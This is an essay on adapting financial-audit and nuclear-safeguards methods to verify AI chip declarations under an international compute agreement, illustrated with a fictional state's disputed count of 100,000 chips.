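Koopmanschap and Barten are more worried about hidden sites. They expect that monitoring known sites and tracking new chips will remain workable as the number of chips needed for a violation falls, but that finding hidden sites will not. Their argument is the stronger one for chips that already exist, because tracking production cannot find chips that went missing before the tracking began. If the tracking works, hidden chips are mainly a problem when parties join the agreement, so the opening declaration would be the hardest to audit.

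### Tolerances and ambiguous findings

Baker writes about detecting "many" undeclared chips without defining the number. Baker explains in a footnote that "many" should mean fewer chips for each part of the check than for the whole check, because the errors in the parts add up. Financial auditors set performance materiality below overall materiality for the same reason.

To estimate the cost of inspections, Baker assumes that a serious violation would require 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year, but doesn't propose this as a tolerance. For compute accounting, Baker and colleagues want declared work to explain "a sufficiently high fraction" of chip use, but they don't specify the fraction.

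Scher and Thiergart's target for verification as a whole is to make a violation multiple orders of magnitude harder. For example, a prohibited training run might take more than 100 times as long. If the run would normally use 100,000 chips and its speed depends only on their number, meeting that target would mean limiting the party to 1,000 hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to reliably find only sites at least ten times that size, even without concealment, so satellites alone couldn't meet the target.

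Baker and colleagues come closest to a procedure for handling discrepancies. They describe five responses to ambiguous evidence, from mildest to most severe:

1. Ask for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from both sides.
2. Investigate the suspicious site or activity more closely, for instance by checking a larger sample.
3. Use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows.
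4. In extreme cases, demand that the party switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation.
5. Impose part of a penalty, or impose a penalty with some probability.

The early steps resemble what a financial auditor does after finding a suspicious record. The last step is very different because it punishes a party while the evidence is still inconclusive. Baker and colleagues reasonably want to deter parties from combining several ambiguous violations into a serious one, but this step would also punish honest parties with poor records. The procedure checks whether a party complied, but not whether a wrong figure was accidental. It also has no equivalent of the auditor's questions about who could have altered a record or gained from doing so.

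The other studies mostly do not cover this subject. Wasil and colleagues leave the handling of violations to future work, and Scher and Thiergart exclude enforcement. Koopmanschap and Barten do not discuss what should trigger a response or how parties should resolve disputes.

According to Baker, when nuclear inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) find a significant anomaly, they first ask the state to explain it. They may then repeat their measurements, sometimes with part of the plant shut down for a recount, or request a special investigation. If the agency cannot verify compliance, it can report the state to the United Nations Security Council without proving that the state diverted anything. Baker calls this principle "guilty until verified innocent", though in practice the agency seems to report only cases with fairly clear evidence of a serious violation. By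 contrast, a financial auditor who lacks evidence can issue a disclaimer without accusing anyone.

### Nuclear material accountancy

Nuclear inspectors also have a statistical method for deciding whether a discrepancy could be a measurement error. They begin with the same calculation as a roll-forward:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock*

The result is rarely zero, even if nobody has taken anything. A plant may hold nuclear material as powder, pellets, fuel rods and scrap, and every measurement of it is slightly wrong. Inspectors therefore need the result's standard deviation, which describes how far measurement errors typically move it from the true value.

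Suppose a plant handles plutonium and reports these invented figures:

| Quantity | Measured amount | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 500 kg | 1 kg |
| Receipts | 1,000 kg | 2 kg |
| Shipments | 980 kg | 2 kg |
| Closing stock | 515 kg | 1 kg |

The material unaccounted for is 500 + 1,000 − 980 − 515 = 5 kg. If the four measurement errors are independent, the standard deviation of this figure is the square root of 1² + 2² + 2² + 1², or about 3.2 kg. If the errors also follow a bell curve, they would produce a gap of 5 kg or more about 6 percent of the time even if nothing were missing.

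Inspectors also need to know how much missing material would matter. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", its estimate of the amount needed to make one nuclear weapon. Baker gives this as 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics think a weapon could need two to eight times less. The significant quantity serves a similar purpose to materiality, but it depends on what someone could do with the missing material rather than on a percentage of the total.

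The calculated gap is 5 kg, but 8 kg or more could still be missing. If 8 kg were missing, measurement errors would bring the calculated gap down to 5 kg or less about 17 percent of the time. If the inspectors raised an alarm at 5.2 kg, which limits false alarms to 5 percent, they would detect a loss of 8 kg about 81 percent of the time.

The method works less well at large plants. If every amount and every error in the table were ten times as large, the standard deviation would be about 32 kg, and the inspectors would have to set the alarm at 52 kg to keep false alarms at 5 percent. They would detect an 8 kg loss only 8 percent of the time. At such a plant, besides the accounts, they would also need seals, cameras and other evidence that nobody had removed material.

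The calculation also fails if the errors are not independent. A scale that always reads a little heavy can create or hide a gap, and weighing again on the same scale won't correct the error.

Baker found no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards agreements, so there is no observed detection rate to compare with these calculations.

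### Whole chips and measured kilograms

Chips come in whole numbers, so two careful inspectors who count the same room should get exactly the same answer. Two good scales may give different weights for the same container of powder, but a chip count has no natural standard deviation. Its errors come from duplicated rows, forgotten buildings, wrong dates and misunderstood rules. These errors don't follow a bell curve, since one forgotten building might hold 50 chips or 8,000.

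An auditor therefore has little reason to dismiss a gap of 500 chips as normal measurement error. The auditor can find out which 500 serial numbers appear in one list and not the other, which is impossible with missing powdered nuclear material. If all 500 belong to one shipment that arrived the day after the reporting date, the explanation is probably innocent. Chips are more like nuclear fuel assemblies, which inspectors already track by serial number, than like powder.

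The statistical method is more useful for evidence that measures chips indirectly. A gap of 2,000 chips between a declaration and the maker's list of serial numbers needs an explanation. At a 100,000-chip site, the same 2,000 chips account for only 2 percent of electricity use, a difference the weather might explain. An agreement should therefore set a separate tolerance for each kind of evidence, narrow for serial numbers and wide for electricity.

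A significant quantity for chips would also need regular revision. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the compute needed for dangerous capabilities to fall as algorithms improve. If that amount halved every year, a threshold of 10,000 chips would have to drop to 2,500 after two years to cover the same capability. Newer, faster chips would lower the number further, unless the agreement measured compute in a common unit such as H100-equivalents.

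Estimates of training compute need a different margin. Scher and Thiergart cite the European Union's AI Act as one of the laws that set a threshold for the number of operations in a training run. A developer can estimate that number from the number of chips it used, their peak speed, their running time and their efficiency. Suppose 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, run for 30 days. They perform about 1.04 × 10^25 operations at 40 percent efficiency and about 1.30 × 10^25 at 50 percent. The second estimate is 25 percent higher, although both assume exactly 10,000 chips.

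A regulator could reasonably accept a margin that wide for the operations used to train one model, but in a chip declaration it would let a party with 100,000 chips omit 25,000 of them.

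## Testing the audit practices on a disputed chip declaration

Norland is a fictional state, and all the figures about it below are invented. It belongs to an agreement that forbids training runs of more than 10^25 operations unless the other parties approve them. Every 90 days it declares its AI chips, and an international inspectorate checks the declaration. The latest declaration lists 100,000 chips, all of one type and on one campus, but other records point to 104,000. The inspectors must decide whether the gap matters, what caused it and what they can honestly report.

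Malaysia may soon collect similar declarations from real data centers. It plans to make them disclose how much electricity they use and how many graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common AI chips, they import, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). The GPU requirement will cover only chips under US export controls, and a data center bill should reach Parliament in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The minister has not said whether operators must give serial numbers or whether officials will inspect sites. Malaysia would need both to carry out most of the checks that follow.

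### How many missing chips would matter

The other parties care about what hidden chips could do, so the inspectors set materiality by use. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, gives the calculation:

*chips needed = operations in the run ÷ (operations per chip per day × days)*

A chip running at 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second performs about 3.1 × 10^21 in 90 days. About 3,200 hidden chips could therefore complete a forbidden run between two declarations.

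That is 3.2 percent of Norland's 100,000 chips but only 0.32 percent of a fleet of a million. A fixed 5 percent rule would let Norland omit 5,000 chips, enough for one and a half forbidden runs every 90 days. With a million chips, it could omit 50,000, enough for 15. The rule becomes more lenient as fleets grow, because a forbidden run needs the same number of chips whatever the size of the fleet.

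The threshold depends heavily on what the agreement forbids. Among the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, outright limits on a training run range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

| Limit on one run | Chips needed for 90 days | Share of 100,000 chips | Share of 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 320 | 0.32 percent | 0.032 percent |
| 10^25 operations | 3,200 | 3.2 percent | 0.32 percent |
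| 10^27 operations | 320,000 | More than the fleet | 32 percent |

The threshold also depends on chip speed and time. Shavit uses an H100's theoretical peak of 10^15 operations a second, which would lower Norland's threshold to about 1,300 chips. Real training runs don't reach that peak, so the figure is very cautious. Time is a more serious concern, because hidden chips can keep working after the next declaration is due, and about 800 could finish the run in a year. A threshold of 3,200 is reasonable only if the inspectors settle each discrepancy soon after they find it.

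The agreement must also say which operations count. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that an operator honestly describes as 10^25 operations may have involved 1.5 × 10^25.

The inspectors plan their tests around 2,400 chips, or 75 percent of materiality, to leave room for chips they haven't found. Shavit similarly suggests that a checker can aim to detect a fraction of the forbidden size, but the purpose there is to catch a run before it finishes.

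Materiality by use works poorly for small holders. A party with 10,000 chips could omit 3,000 and stay below the threshold, though a register that misses almost a third of the stock is plainly unreliable. Inspectors should therefore also calculate a percentage threshold and apply whichever of the two is lower.

Governments already set absolute limits on computing power. A US rule of November 2026 requires a license to export advanced chips to a data center that will give companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100s. The limit doesn't rise with the size of the data center, and it applies across linked data centers, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting the chips between buildings.

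### What the power meter and the floor sample can settle

The campus draws 154 megawatts. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, including cooling, that implies 110,000 chips, or 10,000 more than Norland declared. The estimate has a standard deviation of 11,000 chips, because the inspectors don't know exactly how hard the chips are working or how much power the cooling takes.

The excess is about three times materiality but less than one standard deviation of the measurement error. If the declaration were exactly right, measurement error would produce an estimate of 110,000 or more about 18 percent of the time. If 3,200 undeclared chips were running on the campus, the chance of an estimate that high would be about 27 percent. Because these probabilities are close, the estimate is weak evidence of undeclared chips.

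A low reading would not have cleared Norland either. If the inspectors set their alarm so that an accurate declaration would trigger it 5 percent of the time, they would detect 3,200 hidden chips only 9 percent of the time. To detect them 90 percent of the time, they would need an estimate ten times as accurate. The Vanguard USA reported that Tom's Hardware made a similar point about Malaysia's plan, calling it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips at a site from power alone.

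The floor sample is much more informative. The inspectors number every chip position on the campus, pick 300 at random and look up each chip's identifier in the declaration. All 300 are listed. If 1 percent of the chips on the floor were unlisted, a random sample of 300 would include none of them only about 5 percent of the time. The inspectors can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of the chips, or about 1,000, are unlisted. This calculation requires that the inspectors choose the positions themselves, and it covers only rooms they could enter.

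### Reconciling the stock

The inspectors then do a roll-forward from the previous declaration:

| Item | Chips | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 80,000 | Norland's previous declaration |
| Arrivals | + 32,000 | Chip makers' shipment records |
| Retirements | − 6,000 | Norland's scrapping records |
| Transfers out | − 2,000 | Confirmations from the recipients |
| Expected closing stock | 104,000 | |
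| Declared closing stock | 100,000 | |
| Gap | 4,000 | |

The gap exceeds materiality, so the inspectors can't close the audit without an explanation. Norland produces documents for 2,500 of the missing chips. Customs entries confirm that 1,700 were still at sea on the reporting date, and the maker's credit notes confirm that Norland had returned 800 faulty ones. These are good explanations because other organizations hold matching records. The inspectors will also check that the 1,700 appear in the next declaration.

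That leaves 1,500 chips. If they were on the campus but not on the list, the floor sample would have had only about a 1 percent chance of missing them all, so they are probably somewhere else. They may be in a customs warehouse, a thief may have sold them, or Norland may be running them at another site. The inspectors can match the makers' serial numbers against the declaration and ask Norland where each missing chip is.

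A gap of 1,500 chips is below materiality but not trivial. Adding the 1,000 chips that the floor sample can't rule out brings the possible total to 2,500, so the inspectors could have missed only about 700 more elsewhere before the total reaches materiality. Time matters too, because 1,500 chips could complete the forbidden run in about 193 days. The inspectors can reasonably report that they found no material misstatement, list the 1,500 as unexplained and require an answer before the next declaration. They have no basis yet for calling the gap an error or a fraud.

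Norland's own records are the weakest part of the calculation. The inspectors should test its claim to have scrapped 6,000 chips, because that number is almost twice materiality and Norland alone vouches for it. If Norland had scrapped none of them, it would hold 107,500 chips, but the closeness of that figure to the 110,000 estimated from the power meter is not evidence of false scrapping. If the 6,000 chips were running on the campus, the floor sample would almost certainly have included some of them, and if they were running elsewhere, they would not affect the campus meter.

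### When the missing 1,500 become more serious

Suppose another gap of 1,500 chips appears in each of the next three declarations. The inspectors start each roll-forward from the previous declared total, so a chip that Norland still hasn't listed is missing from both the opening and closing totals and creates no new gap. The four gaps therefore add up to 6,000 missing chips. The running total passes the materiality threshold in the third period, like the small yearly errors that SAB 108 addresses, which build up over time. With 6,000 chips, Norland could complete the forbidden run in about 48 days.

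Inspectors can use serial numbers to check whether slow paperwork explains the missing chips. If Norland is just registering chips late, the first 1,500 will appear in the second declaration and offset the chips newly missing from it. If the first 1,500 are still missing nine months later, slow paperwork is a poor explanation, especially as the inspectors have asked about them each time. Norland would then have to amend all four declarations. Its failure to list chips it knew about would also be evidence of intent, though not proof, since its staff might honestly dispute whether the rules cover them.

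#### Altered identifiers

Suppose instead that 12 of the 300 sampled chips carry a label that doesn't match the identifier stored inside the chip. This may be an innocent error, with technicians having replaced faulty boards and left the old labels on the servers. In that case, maintenance records should show each repair and no identifier should appear twice. If the same identifier turns up on two machines, someone has probably copied it to pass off an undeclared chip as a declared one.

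Copied identifiers would be grounds to suspect fraud even if only a few chips had them. The floor sample relied on the labels, so its result would no longer be reliable. The inspectors would have to read the identifiers from the chips themselves, recheck the earlier samples and find out who could change the labels. As in the warehouse with the forged repair slips, scaling up from 12 in 300 to 4,000 chips would be unreliable.

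#### Ten errors in the same direction

Suppose that, over several audits, the inspectors compare the declarations with the chips Norland held on each reporting date. They find ten discrepancies, and all ten make the fleet look smaller. If the errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of all ten making it look smaller would be 1 in 2^10, or 1 in 1,024. Neither assumption is safe, so this figure may overstate the evidence of deception.

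Late registration in a growing fleet produces errors in one direction. If Norland records every movement a week late, about 2,500 of the quarter's 32,000 arrivals will be missing from the register on the reporting date, and about 600 of the 8,000 chips that left will still be on it. The declared total will be about 1,900 too low, and such delays will understate it in every quarter in which more chips arrive than leave. If they make each error 90 percent likely to favor Norland, all ten errors will favor it about 35 percent of the time.

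The errors may also share a cause. If one misread rule produces a discrepancy at each of ten reporting dates, the ten discrepancies reflect a single mistake. The inspectors' search may be biased too, because under a compute limit they mostly look for omitted chips and so will mostly find errors that favor the declarer.

The test is more useful after the inspectors remove errors with a known cause. If seven of the ten errors come from late registration, the other three would all favor Norland by chance 1 time in 8, which is hardly suspicious. The inspectors can also compare how promptly Norland records different events. If it removes scrapped chips the same day but takes a week to add new ones, it can keep prompt records and should have to explain why it records arrivals late.

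### What AI researchers already borrow from financial auditing

Brundage and colleagues borrow several ideas from financial auditing, including the separation between a company's claims and an outsider's check of them. They compare system cards, the documents in which developers describe their AI systems, to financial statements. They compare records of how a company used its computing power to internal controls, which an auditor should test. They also distinguish error from fraud, and note that a company that fails to account for its computing power may not understand its own activities or may be trying to mislead the auditor.

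They acknowledge that financial audits have a poor record of catching deliberate fraud, and conclude that an AI audit must either openly exclude some kinds of deception or require unusually deep access, intensive testing and strong penalties. Their four levels of assurance follow from this choice. At the lower two, auditors may find errors but are less likely to find fraud. Even at the second level, auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, and they can't detect undisclosed training runs.

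Only the highest level is meant for a party that will exploit every opportunity to cheat. It calls for several audit teams chosen independently of one another, short-notice inspections, rewards for whistleblowers who reveal unaccounted-for computing power, and taking sample chips apart to look for tampering. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought this level might be ready in late 2027 if major investment began soon. Norland's inspectors fall well short of this level because they rely on shipment records, Norland's scrapping records and one floor sample. They should therefore state in their report that their inspection could miss a determined deception.

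Brundage and colleagues offer no materiality threshold and write that nobody yet agrees on how large a change in an AI system should require a new audit. Chips are an easier case than AI systems because the inspectors can calculate what a given number of chips could do.

### Suspicion when no court can decide intent

When a financial auditor suspects fraud, a court or regulator can settle whether it occurred. Under a compute agreement, there may be no court with authority over Norland, so a suspicion might never be resolved.

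Most of the agreement can work without a ruling on intent. Norland must list the 1,500 chips whether it forgot them or hid them, and the inspectors can increase their testing on suspicion alone. The agreement can also attach consequences to things inspectors can observe, such as copied identifiers or a refusal to correct a known omission, much as researchers sort restatements by visible signs of suspected fraud. If a penalty depends on intent, the parties would have to leave it to a political body or do without it.

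States can sometimes prosecute the people involved in national courts. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that prosecutors in Singapore have brought 41 charges against a company director over purchases of 917 servers containing restricted Nvidia hardware. They allege that his companies had reason to believe the servers were linked to criminal activity. But a state that had ordered its own officials to hide chips would probably not prosecute them.

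The distinction between suspicion and guilt can also become an excuse for doing nothing. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November 2026 that he had received no evidence of illegal re-exports and wanted to see shipping manifests before proceeding. "We cannot simply accuse," he said, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. He was right that accusations need evidence, but an auditor who needed proof before asking questions would rarely find any. His ministry, however, had already begun working with customs to find out whether chips had left the country.

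This practice suits compute audits well, provided that the agreement requires little evidence to start an inquiry and more to accuse anyone.

### Thresholds that invite use up to the limit

If Norland knows that materiality is 3,200 chips, it may decide to hide 3,100. Companies already design products around published limits, which is legal. Nvidia developed its H20 chip to comply with US export rules, and the United States later banned its export to China as well, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Malaysia's plan to cover only export-controlled GPUs would allow something similar, because a chip designed to fall outside the controls would also fall outside the declaration.

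The parties can't keep the forbidden training size secret, because nobody can obey an unknown rule. Anyone who knows that size can estimate materiality, but the inspectors can withhold their lower working threshold, their sample sizes and the rooms they will visit. They also add up omissions across sites and periods, so Norland can't hide 3,100 chips in each of four quarters.

The materiality threshold should never allow anyone to hide a small number of chips. If the agreement also requires an accurate register, as US law requires accurate books, Norland would break it by knowingly omitting even 50 chips. The threshold would only determine how thoroughly the inspectors must check and what they must say about the declaration as a whole.

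A party could still hide 1,500 chips, have a plausible excuse ready and gain about half the compute for a forbidden training run every 90 days. Layered thresholds make this harder to repeat, but they can't prevent it the first time. They are still much better than a single threshold, as long as the parties revise them when chips become faster or the limit on training changes.

### Amended declarations

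Norland needs a way to correct honest mistakes without causing a diplomatic crisis each time. But it could abuse this by deliberately declaring too few chips and amending the figure only if someone notices, after it has already used the undeclared chips.

The agreement should therefore treat an amendment differently depending on who found the mistake. Brundage and colleagues describe legal protections for organizations that discover a violation through systematic auditing, disclose it promptly and correct it, with exceptions for serious or bad-faith cases. Norland could receive similar treatment if it reported the 1,500 chips before the inspectors asked about them. It should get much less credit if it waited until the inspectors had the serial numbers.

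The original figure should remain on record beside the corrected one. Norland should also have to show where the omitted chips were and what they were used for while missing from the list. If it had left them in crates by mistake, warehouse records and seals might satisfy the inspectors. If the chips had been running, Norland would have to account for what they computed.

The inspectors also need a chance to correct their own mistakes. Brundage and colleagues would let a company respond to draft findings, correct factual errors and supply missing evidence. Its objections would go on the record, and any remaining disputes would go to arbitration. They add that this right must not let the company influence the conclusions. The right is useful in Norland's case because, without its customs entries and credit notes, the inspectors would have reported a gap of 4,000 instead of 1,500.

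Unlike an amendment, an update reports something that has changed since the reporting date. Norland receives 32,000 chips a quarter, which adds up to a material number every nine days, so even a perfect declaration soon goes out of date. Quarterly declarations are enough only if Norland also reports large arrivals as they happen. With that addition and a penalty for deliberate omissions, amended declarations are among the easiest practices to adopt.

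### Skepticism and the sites outside the sample

The floor sample covers only the campus, so even a larger one would not find chips in a building that Norland never mentioned. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, 3,200 hidden chips would draw about 4.5 megawatts, below the 10 megawatts at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to find a data center reliably. They cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide that use more than 0.1 megawatts, too many for inspectors to visit them all.

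They can look for the chips in records that Norland doesn't control. For example, Bloomberg reported that servers made by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte were at a Shanghai data center. In November 2026, Gigabyte used the serial numbers to trace them to shipments it had made to a Malaysian customer a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte said it didn't know how they had got to Shanghai. Its records linked the servers to a customer but wouldn't have revealed the Shanghai site by themselves, because reporters first had to find the serial numbers in Chinese documents.

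Inspectors can use shipment records to discover that some of the 32,000 new arrivals are missing from Norland's list, even if nobody knows where those chips are. To find chips that Norland omitted from its opening stock of 80,000, they would need older sales records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty, proposes obtaining several years of records from manufacturers and distributors and comparing them with the declared sites. Chips that Norland bought secondhand or through a front company might still go undetected.

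Inspectors should therefore be most skeptical about the opening stock and the scrapped chips, where they rely most on Norland's word. A neutral attitude is enough for the 1,700 chips at sea, because the customs entries and the next declaration can confirm them. To deal with false scrapping, the draft treaty sensibly proposes that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction. Inspectors would then not have to judge from paperwork whether someone had repaired the chips and used them elsewhere.

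A clear statement of scope would also stop readers from taking the floor sample as evidence about the whole country. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes that every important audit record state whether the observation was complete, what it covered and what it left out. The proposal is for audits of AI agents, but it applies directly to Norland. The inspectors should write that fewer than 1 percent of the chips in the rooms they entered were unlisted, not that Norland has declared more than 99 percent of its chips.

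Skepticism helps inspectors choose better evidence, but it can't produce evidence about a site they don't know about, so it only partly answers the objection about hidden sites.

### Refused access and an inability to conclude

Suppose that Norland closes one hall of the campus to inspectors, citing military secrecy. No inspectorate can force its way in, and a state that feels cornered may even leave the agreement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) says that in the 1990s nuclear inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's declarations, which led to its withdrawal from the treaty and to international sanctions.

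An "unable to conclude" result lets the inspectors respond without claiming to know what is in the hall. They can estimate how much the refusal matters from the hall's power supply. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, a 14-megawatt hall could run 10,000 chips, about three times materiality, so the inspectors could not issue a clean report whatever they found elsewhere. A 0.7-megawatt hall could run only 500 chips. The inspectors could then report on the rest of the campus and state the exception, though they should still ask why Norland refused them access to such a small hall.

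Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They cite ISA 705, but under that standard the auditor withholds some or all of the opinion and is not required to assume that the missing evidence is unfavorable. This narrower response suits a dispute between states better, because Norland may have both real military secrets in the hall and a reason to hide chips there.

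Withholding an opinion must still have consequences, or a state could easily avoid a bad report by refusing access. The agreement could give Norland 30 days to offer another form of proof, such as letting a team from a neutral state count the chips in the hall without seeing what they do. If Norland still refused, the inspectors would report the hall's full capacity as unverified, and the other parties could count it against any limit on Norland's chips. The other parties would also have an early warning, which is probably the most any inspectorate can promise against a determined state.

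An audit report should keep readers from mistaking an inspection for a clean result. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, is under investigation over the possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China and denies wrongdoing. Malaysia's trade ministry visited data centers where a Megaspeed subsidiary rents space, and in November 2026 it had to explain that these visits were part of regular monitoring and did not mean it had cleared any company, according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*. A standard report with "unable to conclude" as one of its possible results would have made that clear from the start.

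### Auditors who depend on the party they audit

All of these practices depend on inspectors who can report bad news without putting their own work at risk. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Banning fees that depend on the result doesn't solve the problem, because an auditor may still hope to be hired again. AI evaluators face a similar pressure when they need a developer's goodwill to get access to its next model.

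The Megaspeed case is an example of a weak arrangement. In November 2026 the company hired a US law firm to inventory its GPUs and assess whether it had followed export rules. Tom's Hardware noted that Megaspeed did not disclose how many GPUs it owned or what US officials had examined during their own inspections. The inventory may be accurate, but because the company under suspicion chose and hired the firm, outsiders have little reason to rely on the result unless they can see the evidence or repeat the count.

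Governments can have a stake in the result too. CNA reports that Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021. A regulator in that position has reason to catch smugglers, to protect the country's reputation, but also to avoid findings that would drive investors away. The same would be true of a Norland agency that audited Norland's declaration.

Ghanem and Al-Bander treat independence as a matter of degree. For control of the auditor, the lowest grade is self-review, followed by a second team in the same reporting line, then a separate organization paid by the party it audits. For the highest grade, someone else must appoint and pay the auditor, and the auditor must have enforceable rights of access. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade the evidence separately, by who could have altered it without detection, and an audit's overall grade is the lowest it receives on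 any measure. A fully independent inspectorate would score poorly if it relied on a register that Norland could secretly rewrite.

Adding auditors helps only if they don't all make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that if the correlation between auditors' misses is 0.5, no number of auditors is worth more than two independent ones. Their calculation is about AI auditors built on the same technology, but five national teams that all trusted one chip maker's shipment file would have much the same weakness.

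Brundage and colleagues suggest paying auditors through insurers, a regulator's fund or a levy on the industry, though they say there is little evidence yet on how well these alternatives work. For an agreement between states, the best choice seems to be fixed contributions to a common budget, set several years ahead so that no party can cut them after a bad report. In other fields, auditors often treat a client that provides more than 10 or 15 percent of their fees as a threat to their independence. An agreement between two or three states could not meet such a limit, so secure funding and appointments would have to protect the auditors' independence instead.

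Full independence can conflict with access. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that internal auditors can see more of an organization's secrets at less risk to security, but that outsiders have more reason to doubt their independence. They favor combining an internal head of audit with outside specialists. Norland could likewise let its own staff handle the chips in its most sensitive halls while foreign inspectors chose the sample, watched the count and repeated part of it. If Norland chose the sample, it could limit the inspection to chips it wanted the inspectors to see.
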